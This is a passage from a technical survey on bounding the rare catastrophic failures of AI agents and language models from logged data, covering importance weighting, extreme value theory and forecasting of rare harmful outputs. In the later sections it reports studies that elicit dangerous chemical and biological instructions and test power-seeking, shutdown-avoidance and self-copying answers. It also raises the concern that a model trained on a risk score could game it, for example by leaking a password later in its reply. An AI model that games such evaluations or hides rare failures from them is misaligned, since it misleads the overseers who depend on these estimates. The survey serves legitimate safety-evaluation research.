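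The bound extends to such logs if the evaluator replaces 3 with the exact 95% upper limit for the number of failures observed, which is 4.7 for one failure and 17 for ten. For the earlier log of a million runs with ten catastrophes and W = 10, this gives a limit of 0.00017. The inequality that Bourigault and Bourigault use gave 0.00027, and with no failures it gives 8.6W/n instead of 3W/n. Their inequality gives a tighter limit when the log has many failures with weights far below W. The evaluator has to choose between the two methods before seeing the data, because computing both and taking the lower limit raises the chance of a false certificate.

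### Actions that β never takes

All of these limits need W to be finite. If π sometimes takes an action that β never takes, the ratio for that action has a zero in the denominator.

Consider an agent that maintains a company's servers. The logging policy β never deletes backups. The target policy π deletes them in 1% of runs and otherwise behaves identically. Deletion is harmless in one possible world, because a second copy exists elsewhere, and always catastrophic in another, where there is no second copy. Nothing else goes wrong in either world. The catastrophe probability under π is therefore zero in the first world and 1% in the second, but β produces the same logs in both. Any estimate computed from the log must be wrong by at least half a percentage point in one of the two worlds, however many runs the log contains.

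Plain reweighting gives an estimate of zero in both cases. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) warns that such logs can badly mislead a learning algorithm. The estimator in effect gives every unlogged action an outcome of zero. This discourages the use of an untried action when the outcome is a reward, because the action looks worthless, but makes it look perfectly safe when the outcome is a catastrophe.

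The usual diagnostics don't reveal the problem in this example. Every logged run has a weight of 0.99, so the effective sample size is at its maximum, the number of records. Only the average weight, which is 0.99 instead of 1, shows that something is missing. As with truncated weights, the shortfall is the part of π's probability that the log doesn't cover, so without further assumptions p could be anywhere between 0 and 1%. If π deleted the backups in every run, the range would be 0 to 100%.

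Comparing two policies can be easier than judging one. Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, studies AI agents that choose among software tools, some of which never appear in the log. If the current agent and its proposed replacement use an unlogged tool equally often in the same situations, its unknown effect cancels out of the difference between them. For single decisions with outcomes between l and u, the range that remains for the difference has width

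$$(u-l)\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{a\ \text{never logged}}\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)-\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\big|.$$

If the current agent deletes backups in 1% of cases and the new one in 3%, including all the same cases, the change in catastrophe probability is uncertain by two percentage points. This uncertainty would disappear if the new agent copied the old one whenever it would otherwise take an unlogged action. Li tested this fallback on public tool-calling tasks, and it made the difference in catastrophe probability identifiable in all five runs. But the sampling error was too large to certify an improvement in any of the 15 runs on those tasks. The fallback also keeps the old agent's existing risks, so we can use it to show that an upgrade adds no danger, but not that either version is safe.

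Assumptions can narrow the range. *DOLCE* (2025) describes work that assumes smoothness, for example that similar actions have similar effects. This may be reasonable for drug doses a few per cent apart, but it is much less convincing for catastrophes, which often begin at a threshold, such as the dose at which the heart stops.

Another option is to stop π from taking the unknown actions. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) places a filter between an agent and its environment. The filter treats any action absent from the log for a given state as maximally uncertain, and blocks it if it could lead to harm. The log must therefore cover normal operation but needn't contain any failures. The resulting limit on irreversible actions applies to the filtered agent, and it assumes that the filter's simplified description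 of each state includes everything that affects what happens next. The log can provide evidence against that assumption but can't prove it.

### When the world changes after the log ends

Conditions can also change after a log is recorded, as when customers change, hospitals admit different patients, or attackers learn. UnO requires the user to specify ε, the most by which the CDF under π may have shifted at any return. It then widens the logged period's band, which runs from $F_-(x)$ to $F_+(x)$, so that the band for the new period runs from $F_-(x) - \epsilon$ to $F_+(x) + \epsilon$, with both limits kept between 0 and 1. Chandak and colleagues prove that the wider band keeps the original confidence level.

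The upper limit on the probability of a disastrous return is therefore at least ε, however long the log is. With ε = 1%, which is a small change for most purposes, even a billion runs without a catastrophe are consistent with a catastrophe probability of 1%. The wider band also allows a probability of ε at the worst possible return, so the lower limit on CVaR equals that return for every α up to ε.

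A uniform allowance works poorly for rare events. If the catastrophe rate triples from one in 100,000 to three in 100,000, the CDF moves by only 0.00002 at that point, so an ε chosen to cover ordinary changes in customers is hundreds of times too large for the tail. An evaluator might instead assume that the change multiplies the catastrophe probability by at most some factor c. The zero-failure limit then becomes 3cW/n, which keeps falling as the log grows. Both c and ε have to come from knowledge of the domain rather than from the log because, as Chandak and colleagues acknowledge, earlier data may contain no information about an abrupt shift.

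For gradual change, they estimate the trend from the log. Their method assumes that F(x) at each key point changes smoothly over time, fits a curve to the weighted estimates from successive episodes, and extrapolates it. In their simulated recommender, users' interests drifted over 1,000 logged episodes. The bands that ignored the drift failed to contain the next episode's true CDF, and they did worse as the drift became faster. The bands based on the fitted trend were more accurate and grew wider as the fluctuations increased. However, their confidence level is only approximate, and if the log contains no catastrophes, every estimate is zero, so the method forecasts a probability of zero with no apparent uncertainty.

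*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which derives certificates for AI agents attempting multi-step tasks, gives a similar warning about its own results. Audits do not test the certificates' assumptions about modelling and about transfer to new conditions, and changing those assumptions can change the certified figure substantially.

### Missing probabilities and hidden causes

If nobody recorded β's action probabilities, the evaluator has to estimate them. Chandak and colleagues explain that this biases the estimated CDF. The bias shrinks toward zero as the log grows, provided β chose actions using only information in the log, but UnO's band is no longer guaranteed to hold. The probability estimates are least accurate for rare, dangerous actions, which matter most here. If doctors gave a dangerous drug combination twice in 10,000 comparable cases, the estimate of its probability has a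 relative error of about 70%, and so does every weight based on it.

Information that β used but the log lacks is a more serious problem, because it causes an error that more data won't remove. Suppose operators watch an agent and let it run a risky command only when they can see that a backup exists. If the log shows the commands but not the backups, risky commands appear harmless, and so does a target policy that runs them without checking. Recording the exact probability of each choice won't correct this error, because β never runs the command without a backup. If the operators occasionally let the command through without one, the recorded probability would be low in those runs, so they would get large weights, and the estimate would be correct on average even though the log doesn't show the operators' reasons.

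### Near misses and outside knowledge

When catastrophes are scarce in the log, counting near misses instead may not lower the upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose π itself ran 10,000 times, 1% of the runs came within one safeguard of a catastrophe, and the safeguard held in all 100. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3% on the safeguard's failure rate. Multiplying by the 1% rate of near misses gives a limit of 0.03% on the probability of catastrophe per run, the same as for 10,000 runs without a catastrophe and with no record of near misses.

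Near misses help when the second factor, the safeguard's failure rate, can be estimated from another source. If engineers recreate the near-miss situation 10,000 times and the safeguard always holds, its failure rate is below 0.03% and the product falls to about three in a million, before allowing for error in the near-miss rate. This assumes that the recreated situations are realistic and that every route to catastrophe passes through that safeguard. A log without catastrophes can't confirm the second assumption.

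Detailed records can also keep an evaluator from overcounting failures. *agent-risk* (2026) replays the logs of AI agents to judge proposed changes, including a rule that stops a run early. With a record of harm at each step, replaying this rule gave 39 harmful runs in 1,000, which certifies a harm rate of at most 5.1%. With only a final label for each run, the count was 94 and the certified limit 11.1%, because the label shows that harm occurred but not whether the rule would have stopped the run first.

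Knowledge about particular actions can also tighten a limit. In the backup example, engineers might establish that a deletion is unrecoverable at most one time in 100. The deletions in 1% of runs then contribute at most 0.0001 to p, instead of 0.01. Bourigault and Bourigault also note that W need only bound the weights of runs that end in failure. If weights can reach 25 in general, but only one of the available models can cause the failure and π uses that model at most twice as often as β, then a log with no failures gives a limit of 6/n instead of 75/n. Evidence that only that model can cause the failure has to come from outside the log.

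A Bayesian analysis expresses outside knowledge as a prior distribution over the catastrophe rate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that an informative prior is especially valuable when no event has occurred, because the standard "noninformative" priors give conflicting results. After n clean runs from π, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n with a uniform prior and about 1.9/n with the Jeffreys prior. The paper also warns against using cautious upper limits in later decisions. For example, a policy with 1,000 clean runs would appear a thousand times as dangerous as one with a million, although neither has failed.

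An informative prior can determine the limit almost entirely. Combining a prior worth 100,000 clean runs with 10,000 real ones lowers the limit from 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 37,000, and ten elevenths of that evidence is the evaluator's prior opinion. Using such a prior is reasonable if the opinion rests on records of similar systems, but the evaluator should report it with the result as a separate assumption.

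### Designing the logging policy

An operator who knows in advance that a policy will need evaluation can choose what to log. For single decisions, let g(a) be the probability that action a leads to catastrophe. Apart from a constant, the variance of the estimate is proportional to the sum of π(a)²g(a)/β(a) over all actions. The probabilities that minimise it are

$$\beta(a) \propto \pi(a)\sqrt{g(a)}.$$

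Douglas and colleagues derive this rule for a recommender, where g is the chance that a listener plays the recommended item, and Bourigault and Bourigault derive it for exceeding a budget.

Suppose π takes a risky action 1% of the time. That action leads to catastrophe one time in ten, and the alternative leads to catastrophe one time in 100,000. The best logging policy takes the risky action about half the time. Estimating p to within 10% takes about 3,800 runs of that policy, compared with about 99,000 runs of π.

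The optimal logging policy needs fewer runs than π but would cause about 190 catastrophes, compared with about 100 under π. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no logging policy can cause many fewer than 100. As long as catastrophes remain a small fraction of the log, a relative error of r requires at least about 1/r² of them, whichever policy collects the data. A better design reduces the number of runs per catastrophe without reducing the number of catastrophes. Douglas and colleagues prove that the event occurs at least as often under the optimal logging policy as under the target policy. They consider this a benefit because the event in their setting is a listener enjoying a song.

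The design saves nothing if π always takes the same action in a given situation, because the best logging policy is then π itself. The design also requires a guess at g before the data exist. Bourigault and Bourigault limit the effect of bad guesses by making a share of the choices uniformly at random. If every guess is within a factor of four of the truth and that share is 10%, the sum above is at most 4.4 times its minimum. In their RouterBench tests, logging designed for the tail reduced the required log size by a factor of 2.3 to 6 for policies that mixed actions with different risks. In a second study, on language models answering reasoning problems, the factor was only 1.1 to 1.3.

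The worst case is to estimate zero risk for an action that is dangerous. Bourigault and colleagues describe how this happens in their method, which uses a short pilot to decide where to collect more data. If the pilot misses a rare outcome, the method allocates too few samples to the situations that produce the worst results. They guard against this by blending the risk-based allocation with one based on how often the policy visits each situation.

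A log designed this way also changes which estimator is best. Suppose a fatal action always ends in catastrophe, π takes it in one run in 1,000, and the logging policy takes it in half of its runs. The fatal runs then have tiny weights, and after only 100 runs the plain estimate has a standard error of 10% of the true probability. Dividing by the sum of the weights, which helped with the earlier logs, would double that error. A log with more fatal runs than expected has a larger numerator and a smaller sum of weights, and both raise the estimate.

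An operator can log catastrophes without real harm by running the logging policy in a sandbox or simulator, and can even choose a policy that fails often. Because the log then records the sandbox rather than the live system, the evaluator must still allow for every difference between the two, and that allowance sets the same kind of floor as ε.

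## Extrapolating beyond the worst recorded outcome

The limits in the previous section depended only on whether each run ended in catastrophe. Logs often also record the size of each loss, and the sizes of the bad but not catastrophic losses may indicate how large the unrecorded ones could be. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics used for this extrapolation. Engineers use it to decide how high to build a sea wall when the records are shorter than the interval between the worst floods.

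The usual method is called peaks over threshold. Choose a high threshold u, keep only the losses X above it, and subtract u from each to get the excesses. A theorem from the 1970s, named after Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, shows that for a very wide class of distributions the excesses approach a generalised Pareto distribution as u rises:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

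The scale σ sets the size of a typical excess, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail decays. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$, so the probability falls by the same factor with each further σ of loss. When ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and ξ equals 1/a, where a is the Pareto index from the section on extreme losses, so CVaR is infinite once ξ reaches 1. Troop, Godin and Yu (2019), in *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, note that all common continuous distributions satisfy the theorem's condition.

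Let ζ be the fraction of runs with a loss above u. The VaR of the loss at level α is the point that a fraction α of runs exceed, so we set ζ times the formula above equal to α and solve:

$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = u + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{\zeta}{\alpha}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

or u + σ ln(ζ/α) when ξ is 0. CVaR then follows from two properties of the distribution. The excesses over any higher level v are again generalised Pareto, with the same ξ and a scale of σ + ξ(v − u), and the mean excess is the scale divided by 1 − ξ. Taking v to be VaR gives

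$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \text{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{\sigma + \xi(\text{VaR}_\alpha - u)}{1 - \xi}.$$

Suppose 1% of runs lose more than u = 10, the scale is 2, and we want the CVaR of the worst 0.01% of runs.

| Shape ξ | Median excess over 10 | VaR at 0.01% | CVaR at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 19 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 30 | 41 |
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 60 | 139 |

A typical bad run is almost the same in all three rows, but the CVaR varies by a factor of more than six. The CVaR depends heavily on ξ, and only the few largest excesses provide much information about ξ.

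### How many tail points it takes

With k losses above the threshold, the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. A log of 10,000 runs would have about 100 losses above 10. If the true ξ were 0.3, the standard error would be 0.13, and a 95% interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.55. Holding σ at 2, those two values give CVaRs of 23 and 108. (The fitted σ tends to fall when the fitted ξ rises, which narrows the range to roughly 26 to 89.)

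Distinguishing a ξ of 0 from 0.3 takes about 160 tail points, and distinguishing 0.3 from 0.6 takes about 250, if we accept a 5% chance of each kind of mistake. If 1% of runs are above the threshold, we need logs of about 16,000 and 25,000 runs, respectively.

Estimating the CVaR itself takes more runs. If ξ is 0.3 and the tail is exactly generalised Pareto, extrapolation needs about 110,000 runs for a standard error of 10%. Averaging the worst 0.01% of recorded losses would need about 270,000, only 2.4 times as many. The difference is larger further into the tail. For the worst one in a million, extrapolation needs about 750,000 runs and averaging about 30 million. But extrapolation needs fewer runs only because it assumes that the tail keeps the same shape over a range where there is little or no data to check it.

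### Where the fit can go wrong

The theorem doesn't specify how high the threshold u has to be. If u is too low, the excesses include ordinary runs that don't follow the generalised Pareto form, which biases the estimate. Raising u leaves fewer points and makes the estimate noisier. Statisticians traditionally choose u by looking at a plot. Troop and colleagues automate the choice with a 2018 method from Bader and colleagues, which tests goodness of fit at a series of thresholds and applies a stopping rule to the results. Troop and colleagues also give a confidence interval for CVaR, but it doesn't account for the error that arises when the tail isn't exactly generalised Pareto.

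Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) acknowledge in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* that passing a goodness-of-fit test is weak evidence about the far tail. For example, we can add to the first row of the table (ξ = 0) an unrelated accident that happens once in 100,000 runs and causes a loss of about 10,000. The accident makes up a tenth of the worst 0.01% of outcomes, so the true CVaR is about 1,020. A log of 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of containing no such accident. The hundred or so tail points would then fit an exponential curve very well, and the estimated CVaR would be about 21. The theorem still holds, because it is about the limit of high thresholds. The threshold of 10 was far too low here, but the log contained no sign of that.

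The fitting method can also build in optimism. Pérez Mendoza and Godin match the mean $\bar Y$ and variance S² of the excesses, which gives

$$\hat\xi = \frac{S^2 - \bar Y^2}{2S^2}.$$

This estimate of ξ can never reach 1/2, whatever the data. For the last row of the table, where ξ is 0.6, the estimated CVaR would converge to about 105 as the log grew, while the true value is 139. Maximum likelihood does not have this limit. Pérez Mendoza and Godin state that the method is valid only for ξ below 1/2, but nobody knows in advance whether a catastrophic tail meets that condition.

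### Training agents with a fitted tail

Troop and colleagues brought these estimates into risk-averse learning in 2019, using them in the multi-armed bandit problem, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown losses and tries to find the one with the lowest CVaR. Fitting the tail worked better than averaging the worst observations for some loss distributions, but not all.

*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) extended the idea to sequences of decisions. Its algorithm runs the current policy many times, fits the tail of the total cost and computes the CVaR. It then changes one policy parameter slightly, runs the policy again and refits the tail above the same threshold. The difference in CVaR shows which way to move that parameter. If no threshold gives an acceptable fit, the algorithm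 uses the ordinary average of the worst runs. In the paper's tests, which included hedging a financial option, the algorithm outperformed methods that used only the recorded distribution.

Repeating this for every parameter is impractical for a neural network. Pérez Mendoza and Godin instead differentiate the fitted CVaR with respect to all the parameters at once, holding the threshold fixed. In their hedging experiments, policies trained this way behaved much like those trained on the ordinary CVaR estimate when market conditions were normal. They lost less in the extreme scenarios at every training sample size tested. The earlier paper *Optimizing tail risks using an importance sampling based extrapolation for heavy-tailed objectives* (2020) extrapolates the gradient of CVaR directly from a less extreme level.

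All of these methods can run the policy they are fitting, at least in a simulator, so every weight is 1. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the off-policy problem. Its algorithm, EVO, requires an extreme quantile of the cost to stay below a limit, and because costly runs are rare, it adds records from earlier policies to the fit. But it multiplies each old cost by the probability ratio between the new and old policies, when it should leave the cost unchanged and weight the record by that ratio. The same mistake inflated the variance in the hospital example of the opening section. If every run cost 10, records with ratios of 3 and 1/3 would enter the fit as costs of 30 and 3.3, creating a tail where none exists. A disastrous run with a ratio below 1 would enter the fit with a smaller cost than it actually had.

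EVO also sets its threshold at the average cost, where the theorem gives little reason to expect a generalised Pareto shape. It still worked well as a training method on simulated robot tasks, where it stayed within the cost limit while earning competitive returns, in one task with only 10 samples in the fit. An accurate ξ can't explain that result, since its standard error with 10 samples would be at least 0.3. An agent that overestimates its tail behaves more cautiously, which is fine for meeting a limit, but someone deciding whether to approve a policy needs an accurate estimate of the tail.

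### When the tail points carry weights

When the log comes from another policy, each tail point needs its importance weight. In a maximum-likelihood fit, we can multiply each tail point's log-likelihood term by its weight and use the weighted share of runs above u as ζ. The effective sample size of the tail points then replaces their count, k. Distinguishing a ξ of 0.3 from 0.6, which took 250 tail points before, now requires an effective sample size of 250. If the weights are most uneven among the worst runs, that may require many times more than 250 actual tail points.

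The most developed theory comes from research on treatment effects, which is off-policy evaluation with a single yes-or-no decision. The target policy treats everyone, and a treated patient's weight is one over the probability of having been treated. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, first use weighted records to estimate $\hat q$, the outcome exceeded with some moderately small probability τ. They then estimate the shape with a weighted version of a classic formula, the Hill estimator:

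$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{n\tau}\sum_{i:\,X_i > \hat q} w_i \ln\frac{X_i}{\hat q}, \qquad \text{VaR}_\alpha \approx \hat q\left(\frac{\tau}{\alpha}\right)^{\hat\xi}.$$

If 1% of outcomes exceed 20 and the estimated shape parameter is 0.5, the level exceeded by one outcome in 10,000 is about 20 × √100 = 200.

The estimated shape can be sensitive to the weights. Suppose $\hat q$ is 10 and the log has four losses above it: 12, 15, 20 and 40. With equal weights, the estimate is 0.67. If the first three losses have a weight of 0.5 and the largest has a weight of 4, that single record raises the estimate to 1.12, which implies an infinite CVaR. The largest losses are likely to have the largest weights when the policy's own actions cause them, as with the fatal runs of policy B.

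Another weakness of the Hill estimator, noted by Deuber and colleagues, is that adding a constant to every outcome changes the estimate. Adding 90 to the four losses and to the threshold, for example to include a fixed cost, lowers the equal-weight estimate from 0.67 to 0.11. The generalised Pareto fit avoids this because it uses only the excesses over the threshold. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* (2026) gives an estimator that avoids the problem in the weighted case too, and needs weaker conditions. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes*, estimate separate extreme quantiles for people with different characteristics.

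Deuber and colleagues prove that, as the log grows, their weighted estimate of the difference between two extreme quantiles becomes normally distributed, and they provide confidence intervals that are valid in that limit. The proof requires that the log contain every factor that affected both treatment and outcome, and that the probability of treatment stay between some c and 1 − c, so no weight exceeds 1/c. It also requires a heavy tail that approaches its Pareto form in a regular way (a "second-order" condition). These results do not bound the error for a log of a given size. For a sequence of decisions, the corresponding limit on the weights would grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

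If the weights have a known maximum W, an evaluator can bound the CVaR of π more crudely, without a weighted fit. Any loss is at most W times as likely under π as under β, so the CVaR of π at level α is at most the CVaR of β at level α/W. The evaluator can therefore fit the unweighted log and extrapolate further, to level α/W. If W = 10 and the middle row of the table describes β, the CVaR of π at 0.01% is at most β's CVaR at 0.001%, which is 79 instead of 41. One badly weighted record can't distort this bound, but the bound still depends on the fitted shape and is far too loose for long trajectories.

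Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Extreme and Unobserved Data*, prove finite-sample error bounds for a different quantity, which is how much a treatment, such as spending on flood defences, changes the average damage when an external shock is extreme. They assume that damage grows as a power of the size of the shock, and that the log records that size. This lets them estimate the treatment's effect relative to shock size from moderately large shocks, and use extreme value theory to model how large shocks get. They give weighted and doubly robust versions of the estimator.

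They tested both versions on 2,894 measurements of waves and storm surges off south-west England, with simulated treatments and damage. They used the first 1,000 measurements as the log and an estimate from the rest as the reference value, in place of the truth. Across four settings, the reference values were between 0.13 and 0.20. The new estimates ranged from 0.13 to 0.44, compared with 7.9 to 41.9 for standard methods applied to the extreme records alone. The worst new estimate was more than three times its reference value, but still much closer than any of the standard estimates.

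The finite-sample bounds need a tail very close to Pareto. They also need the growth exponent, which Tan and colleagues estimate by a heuristic with no guarantee. Even if the exponent is known and conditions are otherwise favourable, reducing the bound tenfold takes about 3,000 times as much data when the Pareto index is 1.5. The most important assumption for this subject is that the shock is independent of the treatment. This is reasonable for storms, since flood defences don't cause them, but it fails for an agent whose own decisions create the extreme event.

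### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

Extreme value theory needs a quantity that varies in size. A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so it is recorded as a one or a zero, and a log with no catastrophes contains only zeros. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure how close each test came to failure. A language model chooses its words at random, so a query that it refuses today might get a harmful answer on another try. A query's elicitation probability, p, is the probability that it produces the behaviour. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, one pass through the model gives p exactly, even when p is one in a billion.

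A developer can test perhaps a thousand queries before release, while users will send vastly more. The aim is to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities among n future queries from m test queries, where n is much larger than m. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with p and spreads out the tiny probabilities. They take the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of the fraction of queries that reach each one, fit a straight line and extend it.

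Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the line gives a score of −2.5 for the one-in-100 query and −2.2 for the one-in-1,000 query. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of about 0.0005% and 0.012%, so the model looks safe. But each tenfold increase in rarity adds 0.3 to the score, so the one-in-100,000 query should score −1.6, a probability of 0.7%, and the one-in-10-million query should score −1.0, a probability of 6.6%.

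A straight line on this plot corresponds to a generalised Pareto tail with ξ fixed at 0. Fixing ξ removes the parameter that was hardest to estimate, but it requires assuming that the transformed scores have exactly this kind of tail. Jones and colleagues justify the choice partly by analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, in which the logarithm of the loss falls steadily as the amount of training increases. That analogy is suggestive at best, so the method has to be judged by how well it predicts.

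Their main test concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model generated 100,000 queries meant to extract the instructions, and the researchers measured p for two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

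Across a wider range of settings, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 future ones, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, and 34% were too low. For comparison, Jones and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to −ln p. Those forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, and by larger amounts. This is good evidence for fitting only the top of the data, because ordinary queries mostly determine the shape of the log-normal curve.

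The average error is less reassuring, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

They also forecast two other measures of risk. One is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set level, when too few test queries had exceeded it to estimate the fraction directly. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the log-normal fit. The other is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the harmful output when each is tried once, $1 - \prod(1 - p_i)$, which can be high even if every $p_i$ is low. With 1,000 test queries and up to 500,000 future ones, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal fit.

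Counting only a specific sentence as harm is narrow, so in a smaller test Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted how many contained a key piece of information. When no test query had produced that information more than half the time but a future one would, the forecast predicted this in 75% of cases. Another experiment used 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and multiple-choice questions on seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecast's average error in the highest probability of a bad answer was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a bad option on a questionnaire may have little to do with what a model does as an agent.

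All the tests drew the trial and future queries from the same source, and the future set was at most about a thousand times as large. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, at least 2,000 times as many as in their largest test, but they did not check this because generating so many queries would cost too much.

### Why the forecasts miss

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, work out where the error comes from. They split it into three parts.

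Noise arises because ten points only roughly determine a line. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from the scale of the model's tail. For a forecast from 44 tests to 891 future tasks, a typical error is equivalent to misjudging the number of future tasks by a factor of about 25, even if the tail is perfectly straight. In the example above, an error that large could lower the forecast from 0.7% to 0.05% or raise it to 4%.

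Forecasts also tend to be too high, because the standard way of estimating how rare each top score is makes the line too steep on average. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the average forecast matches the highest score expected from 4.6 times as many tasks. This bias probably explains why only 34% of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low, and why their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a correction that removes the bias exactly for a straight tail, though most of the noise remains. Without the correction, the bias provides some unintended margin of safety.

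Curvature is the error from extrapolating a curved tail with a straight line. The forecast is too high if the scores have a lighter tail than the line implies, and too low if the tail is heavier.

The last part is the most serious because a rare kind of input may be missing from the test set but present in deployment, like the unrelated accident earlier in this section. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of one prompt in 100 million that makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, and a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. The line then describes only the common inputs, so the forecast is too low.

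They tested the forecasts on real prompts, using messages marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The score was based on the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, whereas the figure in the earlier study was 34%. A likely reason is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from one set of instructions, which makes them similar, while real users send many kinds of prompt.

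### Training the model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum address this by fine-tuning the model to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, use the test set to forecast the result on the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the error. Without a further constraint, this training can reduce the error by making the model worse. In one experiment, the forecast improved greatly while the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. They therefore block any part of the update that would raise an input's risk score.

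In the language-model experiment, the model had to keep a password secret, and about one prompt in 300 was an especially effective attack. The special training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on passwords the model had not seen. Ordinary safety training and a simple correction to the forecast each reduced it by a factor of less than 6. In a simulated grid where 0.15% of layouts contained many traps, the special training reduced the error by a factor of 14, and ordinary training to maximise the return reduced it by a factor of 15. The special training had a clear advantage only after both received the same correction, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

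The improvement on the toxic prompts was smaller. The first attempts ruined the models' replies, but a gentler version kept them normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the typical error, in orders of magnitude, fell by a little under half.

A model trained on a risk score might learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the trained model in none. The forecasts also improved under five forecasting methods not used in training, which suggests that the tail itself had become easier to predict.

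### Whether a better forecaster would be enough

Schwarzer and Niekum argue that when common inputs reveal little about how a model will score on rare ones, no forecaster can work out the rare scores from the common inputs alone. The case for changing the model depends on this claim. The previous section made the same argument about deleted backups, using two possible worlds instead of two models that differ only on the rare inputs.

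This is plainly right as a conditional statement, and it applies equally to the generalised Pareto fit, weighted tails and any cleverer method. How often the condition holds is an empirical question. Jones and colleagues' results show that common inputs can carry a lot of information about rare ones when both come from the same source. The eleven failures on toxic prompts show that we can't assume this, although some of that error may come from curvature, which a better forecaster could reduce.

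The argument also limits Schwarzer and Niekum's own remedy. Their training needs deployment-sized sets of inputs that already include the rare kinds, and they tested it only on new examples of kinds the model had trained on. This gives no reason to expect accurate forecasts for an attack that nobody included. The training also produces a different model, so it doesn't help someone who has to judge a fixed policy from an existing log. It is most useful to a developer who will need many forecasts from small test sets and can collect the rare inputs once, though that developer could also test the original model on those inputs directly.

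## Generating the rare event on purpose and correcting for it

Extrapolation estimates the probability of rare failures from more common results. An evaluator who can choose the policy that generates the data, and can run it in a simulator or sandbox, can instead pick a policy that fails often and then weight each failure down. This is the original use of importance sampling, and the chosen policy is called the proposal. The calculation is the same as before, with the proposal in place of the logging policy β. A good proposal produces many catastrophes with tiny weights, instead of the few with large weights that a careful logging policy produces.

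### The ideal proposal

The estimate of p is an average in which each failing run contributes its weight and each safe run contributes zero. It would have no sampling error if every run contributed the same number. Since the contributions average to p, that number would have to be p itself. Setting $P_\pi(\tau)/P_\beta(\tau)$ equal to p for every failing run τ, and ruling out safe runs, gives the ideal proposal:

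$$P_{\beta^*}(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}\{\tau \text{ fails}\}}{p}.$$

This policy always fails, and its failures occur in the same proportions as under π. The resulting estimate has zero variance, so a single run gives the exact answer. But the formula for this ideal proposal contains p, so nobody can build it without already knowing the answer.

For single decisions, the best logging policy, described in an earlier section, chooses actions in proportion to $\pi\sqrt{g}$, where $g$ is the chance that an action leads to catastrophe. Some error remains because the outcome of each action is still random. If the evaluator controls all the randomness, as in a simulator, $g$ is always 0 or 1 and the same rule gives the ideal proposal.

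Suppose p = 0.0001. Estimating p with a standard error of 10% of its value takes about a million runs of π. A proposal that makes every failing run 5,000 times as likely causes half of all runs to fail and gives each failure a weight of 0.0002. About 50 of every 100 runs from this proposal fail, so the estimate is about 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001. The number of failures in 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 5, so the standard error is again 10%.

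Real proposals raise some failures more than others. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, separate the two sources of error. If a proposal fails in a fraction r of n runs, the squared standard error, relative to p², is

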